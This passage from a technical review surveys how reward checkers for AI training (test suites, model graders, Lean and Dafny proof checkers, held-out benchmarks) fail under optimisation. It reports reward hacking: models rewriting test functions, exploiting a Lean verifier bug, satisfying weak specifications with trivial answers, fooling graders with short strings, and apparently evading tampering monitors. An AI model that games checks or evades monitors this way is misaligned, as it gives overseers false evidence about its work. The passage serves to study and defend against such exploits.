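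In the example with 1,000 outputs, if the errors of the training check and the held-out check had a correlation of 0.39, about 27 wrong outputs would pass both checks before training. Of the outputs that passed both, 93% would be correct, compared with 98% if the errors were independent and 86% if the two checks made the same errors.

That figure may not apply to real code, since Kohli notes that graders' errors may be more or less correlated in code review. Also, no one had trained a generator against these graders. Training may increase the overlap in their errors, as it did for the generators described earlier that learned to fool both their training grader and the evaluation grader.

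### How a held-out check leaks

A held-out check can influence a model even if its verdicts never enter the reward. A team may save 20 checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different points in training, and release the one with the best held-out score. It may also choose the learning rate or the training data by comparing held-out scores. If it reports scores on the same check for several versions, those scores will guide what it tries next.

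Suppose each of the 20 checkpoints has a true solve rate of 70% on similar tasks, and the held-out check has 100 tasks. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of 4.6 points. If the scores vary independently, the highest of the 20 will average about 79%, even though no checkpoint is better than the rest. With 500 tasks, it will average about 74%. Real checkpoints from one run make many of the same mistakes, so the highest score would usually be inflated by less.

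*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows why repeated choices are riskier than a single one. Suppose the held-out score of any model fixed in advance has a one-in-a-million chance of being badly misleading. If a team chooses among 20 fixed checkpoints, the chance that any of their scores is badly misleading is at most 20 in a million. But if the team makes ten such choices in a row, each depending on the last, there are about 10 trillion possible sequences of results, too many for the same argument to give a useful limit.

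If $k$ bits can describe everything the team has learned from the held-out set, the chance of a misleading score increases by a factor of at most $2^k$. The choice of one checkpoint from 20 takes about 4.3 bits to describe. Training on millions of verdicts can reveal far more, so a held-out check usually loses value as evidence much more slowly than one used as a reward.

Dwork and colleagues showed how large the effect can be by generating data in which 10,000 attributes had no relation to a yes-or-no label. They divided the data into a training set and a held-out set of 10,000 examples each, and picked attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in both. A classifier built from 500 of these attributes scored over 63% on the held-out set, but its true accuracy was 50%, no better than a coin toss.

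### Reusing a held-out set safely

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, lets an analyst query the held-out set without direct access to it. For each query, it compares the scores on the training and held-out sets. If they are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget is gone, it accepts no more queries.

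The number of questions the reusable holdout method can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the experiment with random labels, the method prevented the false 63% result, but a reported score could be off by up to 4 points.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a simpler rule for machine learning competitions, where participants submit many predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The rule publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. If the margin is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, a participant can see at most about 100 improvements, however many predictions they submit.

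Without this rule, a participant can climb the leaderboard without learning anything about the problem. The participant submits random sets of answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept set matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With $k$ submissions and $n$ hidden answers, the resulting error on an ordinary leaderboard grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{k/n}$. At that rate, four times as many submissions double the error. The Ladder's error is at most on the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, which hardly grows with the number of submissions.

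This kind of overfitting does not always happen. Blum and Hardt reran a real photo-quality competition with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams. The original leaderboard showed little overfitting, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who respond only to clear improvements are already, in effect, following the Ladder's rule.

The protection weakens when one person holds several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of hidden examples sufficient for a given accuracy under the Ladder grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A public benchmark may have a similar problem if several laboratories learn from each other's scores.

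These guarantees cover only the error from using a limited sample of questions, not faults in how each answer is checked. A heuristic that exploits a gap in a whole pool of tests would do just as well on a fresh sample from the pool, so neither algorithm would detect it.

### The case of SWE-bench Verified

A held-out check can also fail when its problems leak into the text that models learn from, whether or not anyone uses its verdicts as a reward. In February 2026, OpenAI decided to stop relying on SWE-bench Verified. It published an audit of the benchmark's 500 tasks and concluded that scores no longer measured coding ability, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

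In the audit, OpenAI examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. This percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed. But at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, had faulty tests.

The two problems make each other worse. As models solve more of the sound tasks, further gains in score depend increasingly on the faulty ones. A model that remembers the original fix can pass a faulty test by reproducing it, while a model that finds a different correct solution may fail. A higher score may then reflect better memory, in which case a team that chooses models by score is selecting for memory.

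### What a new check costs

Replacing the held-out set is the most direct way to stop leakage, and Dwork and colleagues say that collecting fresh data was previously the only known safe method. If a team detects overfitting 100 times and replaces the set each time, it needs 100 times as much data as for a single test. According to their bound, Thresholdout would need about 10 times as much, ignoring constants and logarithms. Those constants are large, and their experiment used less strict settings than the proof requires.

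For code, the cost depends on how much the team replaces. If it replaces only the tests, it can run the new ones on programs that agents have already written, but someone has to write tests that differ from the old ones in more than their inputs. *SpecBench* has 2,783 hidden tests. A comparable set of new tasks would also need reference solutions, which average 19,500 lines in *SpecBench*, and agents would have to attempt the tasks. Zhao and colleagues spent $38,904 on about 2,000 runs, roughly $19 each, not counting the work of building the benchmark.

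A new set of tasks also makes scores harder to compare over time. If a model solves 70% of tasks on average and each set has 500, its scores on the old and new sets could easily differ by 3 points by chance. To detect smaller changes, a team has to run its older models on the new tasks too.

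## Proof checkers and incomplete specifications

Even fresh tests leave some inputs untested. A proof covers every input, so proof checkers are the most likely to keep their value as evidence of correctness when used as training signals. But somebody still has to write the formal statement to be proved.

### What a proof guarantees

Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel. Dafny is a programming language with a similar check for software. The developer writes a program and a specification, which consists of preconditions on the inputs and postconditions on the outputs. Dafny turns both the program and the specification into logical formulas, and an automatic solver tries to prove that the postconditions hold for every input that meets the preconditions. Loops usually need extra annotations, such as an invariant, which is a fact that stays true on each pass. If the solver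 can't complete the proof, Dafny rejects the program, even if it is correct.

How strongly a pass supports correctness depends on two properties. A checker is sound if everything it accepts satisfies the specification, and a specification is adequate if everything that satisfies it is what the person wanted. When both hold, no wrong output can pass, so the false positive rate is zero for every generator and training has no false positives to reinforce. The argument that training weakens a pass as evidence would then fail, because it assumes that the checker differs somewhere from what the person wanted.

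Soundness is nearly certain for the kernel, but less so for the software around it. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let a search command report success for a proof the kernel had not checked. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, relied on this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that such models "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward", which is a broad conclusion to draw from three proofs. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, and the Lean community has released a stricter evaluator that accepts only a conservative set of axioms.

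Developers can fix faults like these without knowing what any particular theorem is for. Ensuring that a specification is adequate is harder, because the person's intent is not in the file.

### The largest element of a list

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest element of a list of natural numbers. Suppose the specification requires only that the result be at least as large as every element. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, it accepts 100 as well as 5, because it doesn't require the result to be an element of the list.

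| Result for 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | At least as large as every element | Also an element of the list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (the largest) | Accepted | Accepted |
| 14 (the sum) | Accepted | Rejected |
| 100 | Accepted | Rejected |
| 3 | Rejected | Rejected |

If the specification requires the result to be an element of the list and at least as large as every element, the only possible result for a non-empty list is its largest element. Every program that verifies must therefore return that element, however a model came to write it. An empty list has no elements to return, so the specification must either exclude it or define a result for it.

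The weaker specification is less of a problem than the table may suggest. A program that always returns 100 would not verify, because some lists contain 101. A program that returns the sum would verify, but writing and proving it takes a model about as much work as writing the correct one. If the elements were 32-bit integers, though, a program that always returned the largest 32-bit integer would verify, and the same trick would work on any task whose specification required only an upper bound.

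A specification can also be inadequate even if it determines a unique result. If the person wanted the position of the largest element, the stronger specification would accept only programs that give the wrong answer whenever the element's value differs from its position.

### Training on weak specifications

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, ran into this problem when training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against Dafny. The model had to fill in missing code for programming tasks with formal specifications. The study used 618 tasks for training and another 265 for validation. A program earned 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. The reward function also compared each program's specification with the original, and gave 0 to any program that had changed it or switched off verification.

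The average validation reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581 after 430 steps. Because of the partial credit, the final average means that between 53% and 58% of the programs verified. Tan then read the outputs for the five validation tasks that the training software had logged and found two ways the model earned full reward without solving the task as intended.

The specification for a task about packing cowbells required only that the result be at least zero, and the model returned 0. In a task about the area of a farm, the prompt included a helper function that computed the answer. The postcondition required the result to equal the helper's output, and the model called the helper.

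Returning 0 is wrong for almost any cowbell problem, so that pass is a false positive. Calling the helper gives the right area as long as the helper is correct, so that pass is still good evidence that the program works. But it is weak evidence that the model can write such programs. The same is true when a coding agent passes by looking up a published fix.

In both cases, the specifications were fixed, Dafny applied them correctly, and the model tampered with nothing. But five tasks are too few to show how much of the 0.581 came from weak specifications.

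Tan next used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate the specifications in a larger collection of 2,334 tasks, and kept the 1,149 whose specifications it judged faithful to the description, not too revealing and not trivial. In a new run on these, the validation reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The lower reward can't be attributed to better specifications alone, because the filter also removed easy tasks, and the source of the tasks and the output format changed too. A later run ended with 31.1% of tasks verified, but it used a 30-billion-parameter model and allowed four attempts with feedback from Dafny.

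### An audit of Lean benchmarks

Mathematical statements have the same problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five Lean benchmarks, which have 13 versions and about 10,000 problems in total. Their automatic checks produced 4,833 findings, 398 of which included a mechanical proof of an error.

| Benchmark | Versions | Problems | Findings | Mechanically proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 2 | 5,985 | 3,463 | 147 |
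| miniF2F | 7 | 3,166 | 773 | 36 |
| ProofNet | 2 | 742 | 149 | 6 |
| ProverBench | 1 | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 1 | 100 | 78 | 1 |

Some proven findings are counterexamples, specific values for which the theorem is false. Others are theorems whose assumptions contradict each other. For example, an early CombiBench problem assumed that a sequence had no period shorter than some number, but its definition counted zero as a period of every sequence. No sequence can meet that assumption, and anything follows from a contradiction, so a model could prove the theorem without doing any of the intended mathematics. About half of the proven findings appear to come from ProverBench declaring statements as axioms, which a solver could simply cite.

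The other 4,435 findings are warnings. Many concern arithmetic that Lean defines in unexpected ways, such as dividing by zero, which gives 0, or subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers, which also gives 0. A formula that allows such a case may mean something different from the original problem, or the case may never arise. When a language model reviewed the warnings for ProverBench, it dismissed 35% of findings, none of which were confirmed errors.

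None of these figures gives the share of inadequate statements, because one statement can produce several findings and the versions overlap. The checks also miss statements that are true and provable but weaker than the original problem. For example, one problem asked for a proof of an inequality and the conditions for equality, but the formal version left out the equality conditions.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested language models as reviewers for that kind of error on 92 problems, with labels drawn from known errors. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its flags were correct. It can reduce how much a person has to read, but a person still has to check what it flags.

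Faulty statements can raise or lower a benchmark score. After the researchers corrected 20 problems that had been impossible to prove, two provers that had solved none of the originals solved 3 and 2 of the corrected versions. Correcting weakened statements in ProofNet, by contrast, lowered the provers' scores. In training, a weakened or contradictory statement can reward wrong work, while an impossible one only wastes attempts.

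Harmonic's AI prover, Aristotle, appeared to solve Problem 124 from a list of open questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But it had proved a formal version of the problem that was weaker than the one Erdős intended, and nobody noticed the difference until the proof turned out to be trivial.

Automatically translating answers into formal statements adds another source of error. Gupta and Joshi report that a pipeline that does this and then proves the statements has a precision of 84.5%, so 15.5% of the answers it accepts are wrong. A proof checker seldom accepts an invalid proof, so most of these errors probably arise in translation.

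### Scoring the specification

One remedy for weak specifications is to measure how much a specification rules out. Huang, Zhang and colleagues did this for models that write specifications for finished programs. Verification alone is a poor reward for that task, because every program satisfies the specification "true".

The method runs the program on chosen inputs, records the real outputs and replaces them with wrong ones, such as 100 for the list above. A good specification should reject these altered input-output pairs. Half of the reward is for a specification that Dafny can read and verify against the program, and the other half depends on the share of altered pairs the specification rejects.

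The researchers trained four Qwen2.5 models. On 232 programs from a separate benchmark, with eight attempts at each, the largest model's verification rate rose from 11.2% to 16.8%. The share of wrong outputs its specifications rejected rose from 21.4% to 27.0%, so they still accepted most wrong outputs. When the researchers removed the reward for verification, a smaller model rejected more wrong outputs but verified fewer programs than before training. A specification that rejects everything gets a perfect score on the altered pairs, but the requirement that the real program satisfy its specification rules out such specifications.

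Generating the altered pairs for all the benchmarks cost about $250. But these pairs are a finite test suite, so a specification can reject all of them and still allow other wrong outputs.

*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) replaces the finite suite with a second proof. Dafny first proves that the program satisfies the specification. It then tries to prove that any output that satisfies the specification equals the program's output. The second proof fails for the weak largest-element specification, because 100 satisfies it but the program returns 5.

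When they applied this test to three existing benchmarks, 76% of examples passed in DafnySynthesis, 61% in CloverBench and 43% in DafnyBench. A good specification can fail because the task allows several right answers, such as any position at which a number occurs in a list, or because the solver misses a proof that exists. But experts also write faulty specifications. In a sample of 50 expert-written examples from DafnySynthesis, earlier reviewers had found errors in 10%, and Zeng and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in another 18%.

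When models had to write both the program and the specification for new problems, GPT-5 did best, producing a matching pair on 2.65% of problems within four attempts. These models date from 2025, so the low rate is weak evidence about current ones. The more lasting result is that the matching pairs often solved a simplified version of the problem. A program and a specification by the same author can match because they share a misunderstanding.

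Zeng and colleagues translate the specification back into ordinary language so that the user can confirm it. In their experiments, Claude 4 did this instead of a user, so the check is again subject to a model grader's errors. Both scoring methods compare a specification with a program, so neither can detect a mistake that the specification and program share.

### Training against a fixed specification

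*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by giving the agent the specification instead of letting it write one. The agent has up to 20 turns to write the program and the proof, and must return the specification unchanged. An audit compares the returned specification with the original and looks for commands that tell the verifier to assume something instead of proving it.

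The audit's findings override the verifier's result. A program that fully verifies scores between 2 and 3, and an honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1. A program that verifies only because the agent altered the specification scores between −1 and 0, and one that assumes what it should have proved scores −2 or less. Partial proofs earn credit according to how many required facts they establish, and the environment fixes the list of those facts in advance so that the agent can't shorten it.

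With a 35-billion-parameter model, the share of held-out programs that verified rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on DafnyBench, compared with 71.0% with a plain pass-or-fail reward. On SWE-Proof, which has formal models of real Python issues, the share rose from 56.3% to 100%. Ma and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best held-out score, which inflates these figures somewhat.

The gains show that training can improve a model's ability to genuinely satisfy a specification. They are weaker evidence that the programs do what people wanted. In Zeng and colleagues' test, Dafny could not prove that the specification fully determines the program's output for more than half of DafnyBench's examples. If a specification allows more than one output, a program that behaves differently from the intended one can also pass verification.

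A further experiment tested whether software works when an accompanying proof succeeds. For each issue, the agent had to submit a program to be verified by Nagini, a Python verifier, and a patch to the actual repository. Before training on this task, 76.1% of the programs verified, but only 59.6% of the patches passed the project's withheld tests, so on at least 16% of issues the program verified and the patch failed. The best results after training were 88.1% for programs and 72.5% for patches.

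Inadequate specifications explain only part of this gap. The verifier checks the Nagini program, which models the behaviour the issue requires, not the patch. In addition, the issues come from SWE-bench Verified, where some tests reject correct solutions. Still, the tests are the only check on the code that would go into the repository. In a run without a helper model that repairs proofs, the verification rate rose from 84.4% to 89.9%, while the trend in passing patches was indistinguishable from zero.

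### Whether a reviewed specification is enough

The argument does not apply to a fixed specification that people have reviewed, if that specification is adequate. Tan's results show that keeping the specification fixed is not enough, because the model there could not change "at least zero" and did not need to. Review makes an adequate specification more likely, but the flaws in expert-written examples suggest that some inadequate ones will pass review.

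Proofs still limit the damage in a way that tests don't. A coding agent that learns to rewrite test files can do so on every task where it has access to them. With a sound verifier, incorrect work can pass only on tasks whose specifications are inadequate, whatever the model learns on other tasks.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of a team's specifications are inadequate and that, in the worst case, training leads the model to pass all of those tasks with wrong programs. If it writes correct, verified programs for 90% of the other tasks, 94% of its passes are correct. If the other tasks are hard and it manages only 20% of them, the share falls to 79%. The same proportion of inadequate specifications therefore makes a pass weaker evidence of correctness when the model solves fewer of the other tasks.

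Getting the share down to 5% may take a lot of work. Tan cites the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalise a recent result in mathematics, where a team of experts needed a month just to state the key intermediate theorem in Lean. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that the verified operating system kernel seL4 went through extensive revision before its specification matched the intended behaviour. Longer specifications also take more work to review, and the median specification has 16 lines in DafnyBench and 117 in SWE-Proof.

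Proofs have also traditionally taken a lot of work, at 3 to 10 lines for each line of code in published projects. Models can now write many of them, so the specification is the part that most needs human attention. Some of the work of checking a specification resembles testing. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) includes a prompt for an AI auditor, with the suggestion to try special cases of each definition and to prove or disprove special cases of each theorem. Trying the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 with the result 100 would expose the missing membership condition in the same way.

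An easier option is to specify less. A team that can't state everything it wants from a program may still be able to state that the program never reads past the end of an array. A proof of that property remains just as strong after training, because no program that violates the property can pass. The proof doesn't cover the rest of the program's behaviour, which the team has to check with tests, graders or its own reading.

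## Repairing checkers while training continues

Proofs leave much of a program's behaviour for tests and graders to check, and developers may have to repair these checkers as training exposes their weaknesses. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* argues that this work never ends, because no fixed reward stays effective as the generator improves and the checker has to "co-evolve" with it.

The Qwen Team's paper lists three requirements for a checker. It should be scalable, meaning practical to run on every output that training produces. It should be faithful, so that its verdicts reflect what the user wants and not just a narrow part of it. It should be robust, so that its verdicts stay faithful on unusual outputs and under the pressure of training. The team says most checkers meet only two of these requirements. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover little of the user's intent.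 Model graders are scalable and cover more of it, but a strong generator can exploit them. Human experts are faithful and robust, but there are too few to judge millions of outputs.

### Fixed checkers that lasted

Some fixed checkers have lasted a long time. DeepSeek-AI rewarded its first reasoning model with fixed rules for more than 10,000 steps, and the model became much better at competition mathematics. The share of wrong programs that Zhang's weak Python tests rewarded did not grow over 800 steps. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the reward from a small xVerify grader stayed close to the oracle's score. An exploit might still have emerged with a stronger generator or a longer run, so these results don't refute the Qwen Team's claim, and for the same reason the failures of other checkers can't prove it.

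The claim is false for some tasks. A program can check sums of decimal numbers exactly, no matter which model wrote them, and a sound proof checker with an adequate specification never accepts incorrect work. The claim is more plausible for coding agents, which the paper is about, because nobody can write down everything a user wants from a large program.

A reward can also stop working even when the checker makes no mistakes, because the model learns nothing more once every output passes. The Qwen Team counts this as a failure of the reward too. But the remedy is harder tasks, and the checker remains just as reliable for deciding which work to accept.

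In its experiment with monitoring coding agents, the Qwen Team compared a monitor that it kept updating with no monitor at all, so the results can't show how much the updates contributed.

### Asking the question again with new names

In the logic benchmark mentioned earlier, a model is given facts about trains and must find a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones. Suppose train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. The intended answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. But the checker tests only the labels, so the answer "train 0 goes east" also passes.

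*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by checking each answer twice, first on the original task and then on a copy in which every train and car has a new name but keeps its colour, length and other attributes. If train 0 becomes train 17, a rule about red cars still works, but a statement about train 0 no longer applies to anything. An answer that passes the first check and fails the second is a shortcut. The model answers only once, and the method needs no access to its reasoning or weights.

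On the hardest 250 tasks, GPT-5-nano found a general rule 3% of the time and took a shortcut 74% of the time, so only about 4% of the answers that passed the original check were correct. The larger GPT-5 took a shortcut on 4 of 1,000 tasks. Some answers put the list in the form of a rule, such as that a train goes east if it has one of several named cars. Renaming exposed these too.

Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, using the original check as the reward for one and the renamed check for the other. The two checks' scores for the first copy ended about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10, while the gap for the second stayed near zero throughout.

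This is good evidence that closing a loophole stops training from teaching a model to use it. It is weaker evidence that the second model learned general rules, because renaming leaves the attributes unchanged. A model could describe each eastbound train by its own combination of attributes, such as a short red car followed by a long blue one, and join the descriptions with "or". That list would pass both checks but fail on new trains.

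The method also requires a change that breaks shortcuts but leaves real solutions correct. Names are irrelevant to a rule about colours, but many tasks have no feature so clearly irrelevant. Helff and colleagues tested the method only on this benchmark.

### Retraining graders on their own exploits

To repair graders, Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, first searched for responses that fool them. Their graders see a question, a response and a reference answer, and reply yes or no. The researchers had each grader predict the text that would come next where the response belongs, and extended the most likely continuations to as many as seven tokens. They then submitted each string as a complete response and kept those the grader accepted. A generator could plausibly write such strings during training, because they are likely text.

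The researchers tested six general-purpose graders on four collections of questions. In 22 of the 24 combinations, the strings fooled the grader on more than 90% of questions. This is a worst case, because a question counts if any one of what could be hundreds of strings works. The median string worked on 30% of questions. When they added the strings to real but wrong solutions instead, the rate was at most 23% for Qwen and Gemma graders.

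To repair a grader, Li and colleagues fine-tuned it to reject the strings and ordinary wrong answers while accepting correct answers. They tried a simple sample of the strings and a sample balanced across nine kinds of string. The table shows how often the repaired graders accepted strings that the researchers had found with other model families.

| Grader | Before repair | Simple sample | Balanced sample |
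|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 98.3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 30.4% | 32.3% | 10.0% |

The simple sample failed for Omni-Judge because two kinds of string made up most of its training pool. Adding strings could make the repair worse. The rate fell to 4.0% with 10 strings spread over all nine kinds, but rose to 99.9% with 50 strings, most of them from two kinds. Each rate comes from a single fine-tuning run.

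Li and colleagues then repeated their search for exploits on the repaired graders. It succeeded in none of 50 cases for Omni-Judge and none of 807 for Qwen3-30B. The Omni-Judge result means little, because the same kind of search had found very few real exploits before the repair. A harder test used 3,954 new strings found with two other models. On this test, Omni-Judge's false positive rate was 12.25% after balanced training and 31% after simple training. Both figures are shares of questions, so they don't measure what fraction of the new strings still worked.

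The repair also helped during training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 500 mathematics problems, with ten runs against the original Qwen3-30B grader and ten against the repaired one. Five runs against the original grader collapsed, and none against the repaired one did. Average false positives fell from 655 to 42 per 8,000 outputs, and the share of rewarded outputs that were correct rose from 52.5% to 87.9%. Most of the original grader's false positives were empty outputs. The repair removed almost all of these, although it had targeted other exploits.

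A checker that resists known exploits can still fail as a reward. General-Verifier accepted fewer than 4% of the attacks on each collection, but when the researchers used it as the reward, all five runs collapsed because it generated its own answers for solutions that broke off before reaching one.

Li and colleagues repaired each grader once, before training began. A single repair lasted 500 steps with a very small generator. They did not test whether repeated repairs could keep pace with a stronger generator.

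### Searching for wrong programs and patching the tests

The same approach works for test suites. A search finds a wrong program that passes, and someone adds a test that rejects it. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated loop in Rajan's audit repaired 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for a total of $3.60. The loop ran the proposed repairs in an isolated environment, an important safeguard because 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote rejected the correct patch.

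Eleven tasks are too few to show how often a second search would find another wrong program. A loop can also remove most of a suite's weaknesses and still fail, because training can exploit a single one that remains. Suppose a suite has ten exploitable weaknesses, and the search has an independent 80% chance of finding each one. On average, two would remain, and the chance of finding all ten would be about 11%.

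Developers can save money by starting with the worst suites. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing 18 suites in Zhang's study removes about half of the false positives. They also describe work on tool-using agents in which making the graders harder to reach cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success.

Some defects can be found before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) applies fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, to the checker itself. One example it considers is a code checker that accepts printed text as evidence of a correct result. Fuzzing can find only the defects that its inputs happen to trigger.

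The Qwen Team filters out bad tasks instead. An agent explores each code repository and judges whether the task's instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. Training on the tasks it approved improved results on two versions of SWE-bench and left results on a third about the same. Tasks that the model never solved were faulty much more often than the others, so some tasks may look hard only because their tests are bad.

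A new test can serve as a held-out check before it becomes part of the reward. The share of programs that pass the existing tests but fail the new one shows how far the exploit has spread.

### Learning only from failures

A program that fails a valid test is certainly wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this asymmetry in outputs from Qwen3-4B before training. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's figures.

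| Problems | Checker | Fails that are wrong | Passes that are wrong | Wrong outputs that fail | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO (code) | Public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% | 8.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | Public tests | 100% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 9.3 |
| CodeContests (code) | Public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% | 11.5 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Constraint checks | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% | 1.5 |
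| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | Language model | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% | 1.1 |

The 100% figures follow from the assumption that every correct answer passes these checks. Real test suites can reject correct answers, as the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified did.

A high share of wrong solutions among those that pass can result from weak tests or from a model that is rarely correct. A pass on the TACO tests multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 8.3, but only about 6% of the model's programs are correct, so most programs that pass are still wrong. On OlympiadBench, the checker is the problem, because seven out of eight wrong answers pass. A pass therefore hardly changes the odds that an answer is correct, although a fail multiplies the odds that it is wrong by about 23.

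Negative-Only Policy Optimization, or NOPO, makes failing outputs less likely and gives passing ones no direct reward. It has two safeguards. The first weakens the push against an output as the model becomes less likely to write it. The strength of the push is

$$2\sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\text{probability now}}{\text{probability in the reference model}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a setting. If $\beta$ is 1, the strength is 1 when the probability is unchanged and 0.18 once it has fallen to a tenth.

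The second safeguard multiplies each group's update by the share of its outputs that pass. A group with 4 passes in 16 gets a weight of one quarter. A group with no passes gets a weight of zero, because its failures don't show what the model should write instead.

Wrong answers that pass the checker can still become more common under NOPO. If the probability taken from failing outputs went to all passing ones in proportion to their current probabilities, the result would be the same as under pure selection, and a pass would lose its value as evidence. Any advantage over GRPO has to come from departures from this proportional redistribution, such as keeping a wider variety of passing answers.

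The results fit that explanation. The table shows how often at least one attempt solved a CodeContests problem, as judged by a complete set of tests.

| Qwen3-4B | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| After GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| After NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

NOPO preserved and extended the range of problems the model could solve with many attempts. Its gains also carried over better to other problems. After training on CodeContests with NOPO, the model averaged 29.5% with 16 attempts on three unseen code benchmarks, compared with 23.3% after training with GRPO and 23.7% before training.

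With a single attempt, however, GRPO did much better, even though it had rewarded wrong answers that passed the checker. Someone who relies on 16 attempts also has to pick out the correct one, which requires a better checker than the one used in training. Xu and colleagues' method is therefore most useful to a team that has good checks for selecting answers but only weak ones during training.

Users' replies have a similar asymmetry. In the Qwen Team's records of engineers working with a coding assistant, 20.0% of replies after the initial request were negative and only 3.5% were positive. Satisfied users mostly moved on to the next request. A language model assigned these labels, so they can contain grading errors too.

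Training can also combine a flawed checker's verdicts with trusted labels for some outputs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which this correction makes exploitation rarer and correct work more common. The correction had both effects in contextual bandits, simple learning problems where each choice is a single step. Egashira and colleagues periodically use an exact checker, which is a cruder form of the same idea.

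### Penalties, screening and permission to cheat

Another remedy leaves the checker unchanged and adds a monitor for cheating. In a set-up much like Wu and Tang's, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems for 200 steps and let it overwrite the function that ran the tests. Without a countermeasure, the model wrote a wrong program and passed by rewriting the tests about 79% of the time. In another 14% of cases, it solved the problem but rewrote the tests anyway.

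The researchers tried three countermeasures. A penalty lowers the reward for outputs that the monitor flags, and screening excludes those outputs from the update. The third, inoculation prompting, needs no monitor. The researchers tell the model in the training prompt that tampering is acceptable, hoping it will not tamper when that statement is removed.

With an exact monitor, tampering was close to 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with screening. Less accurate monitors gave results that their overall accuracy did not predict:

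- The researchers added errors to the exact monitor until it was right 90% of the time. With a penalty, tampering averaged 15%, because it took over one of the runs.
- A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was right only about 80% of the time. With a penalty, it kept tampering at 0%.
- A language model was right only about half the time but caught 85% to 95% of tampered outputs. The penalty still gave some protection, but two of the three screening runs ended in tampering.

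Screening only withholds the reward for tampering, while a penalty scores tampering below an honest failure. This may explain why poor monitors weakened the penalty less than they weakened screening. False alarms also do harm, and with the language model as monitor, the generator learned much less about solving the problems.

Inoculation prompting was the least predictable method. Some runs ended with little tampering and others with almost constant tampering, and the most protective prompt also harmed the model's performance the most. Across all the methods, most runs either stopped tampering or ended with a tampering rate of 40% to 60%. With only three runs per setting, one run can change the apparent ranking.

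A monitor whose verdicts affect the reward is itself a checker, so training puts it under the same pressure. In the runs that ended in tampering, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training, but it changed little in the others. This suggests that the model learned to evade the monitors, but too few runs ended in tampering to be sure.

Wu and Tang's countermeasure also uses the model's internal activations. It reduces the advantage of outputs whose activations resemble those linked to shortcuts. Gupta and Joshi report that it cut Phi-4-mini's tampering from nearly 100% to 24.9% and raised the share of problems solved to 12.0%, though the copy trained without access to the test function still solved more.

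### Training a critic alongside the generator

The most direct test of the Qwen Team's claim is to compare a fixed critic with one that keeps learning. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains two language models against each other. The generator writes a biography or a program. The critic then identifies one likely error, such as a wrong date or an input the program can't handle, and an external validator checks whether the error is real. The critic gets the reward if it is right, and the generator gets it otherwise.

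This approach needs far fewer checks than testing everything. For eight-sentence biographies, a method that verified every fact made about 439,000 calls to the validator, and 86.7% of the trained model's facts were correct. Training with the critic took about 77,000 calls, and 88.9% of the facts were correct.

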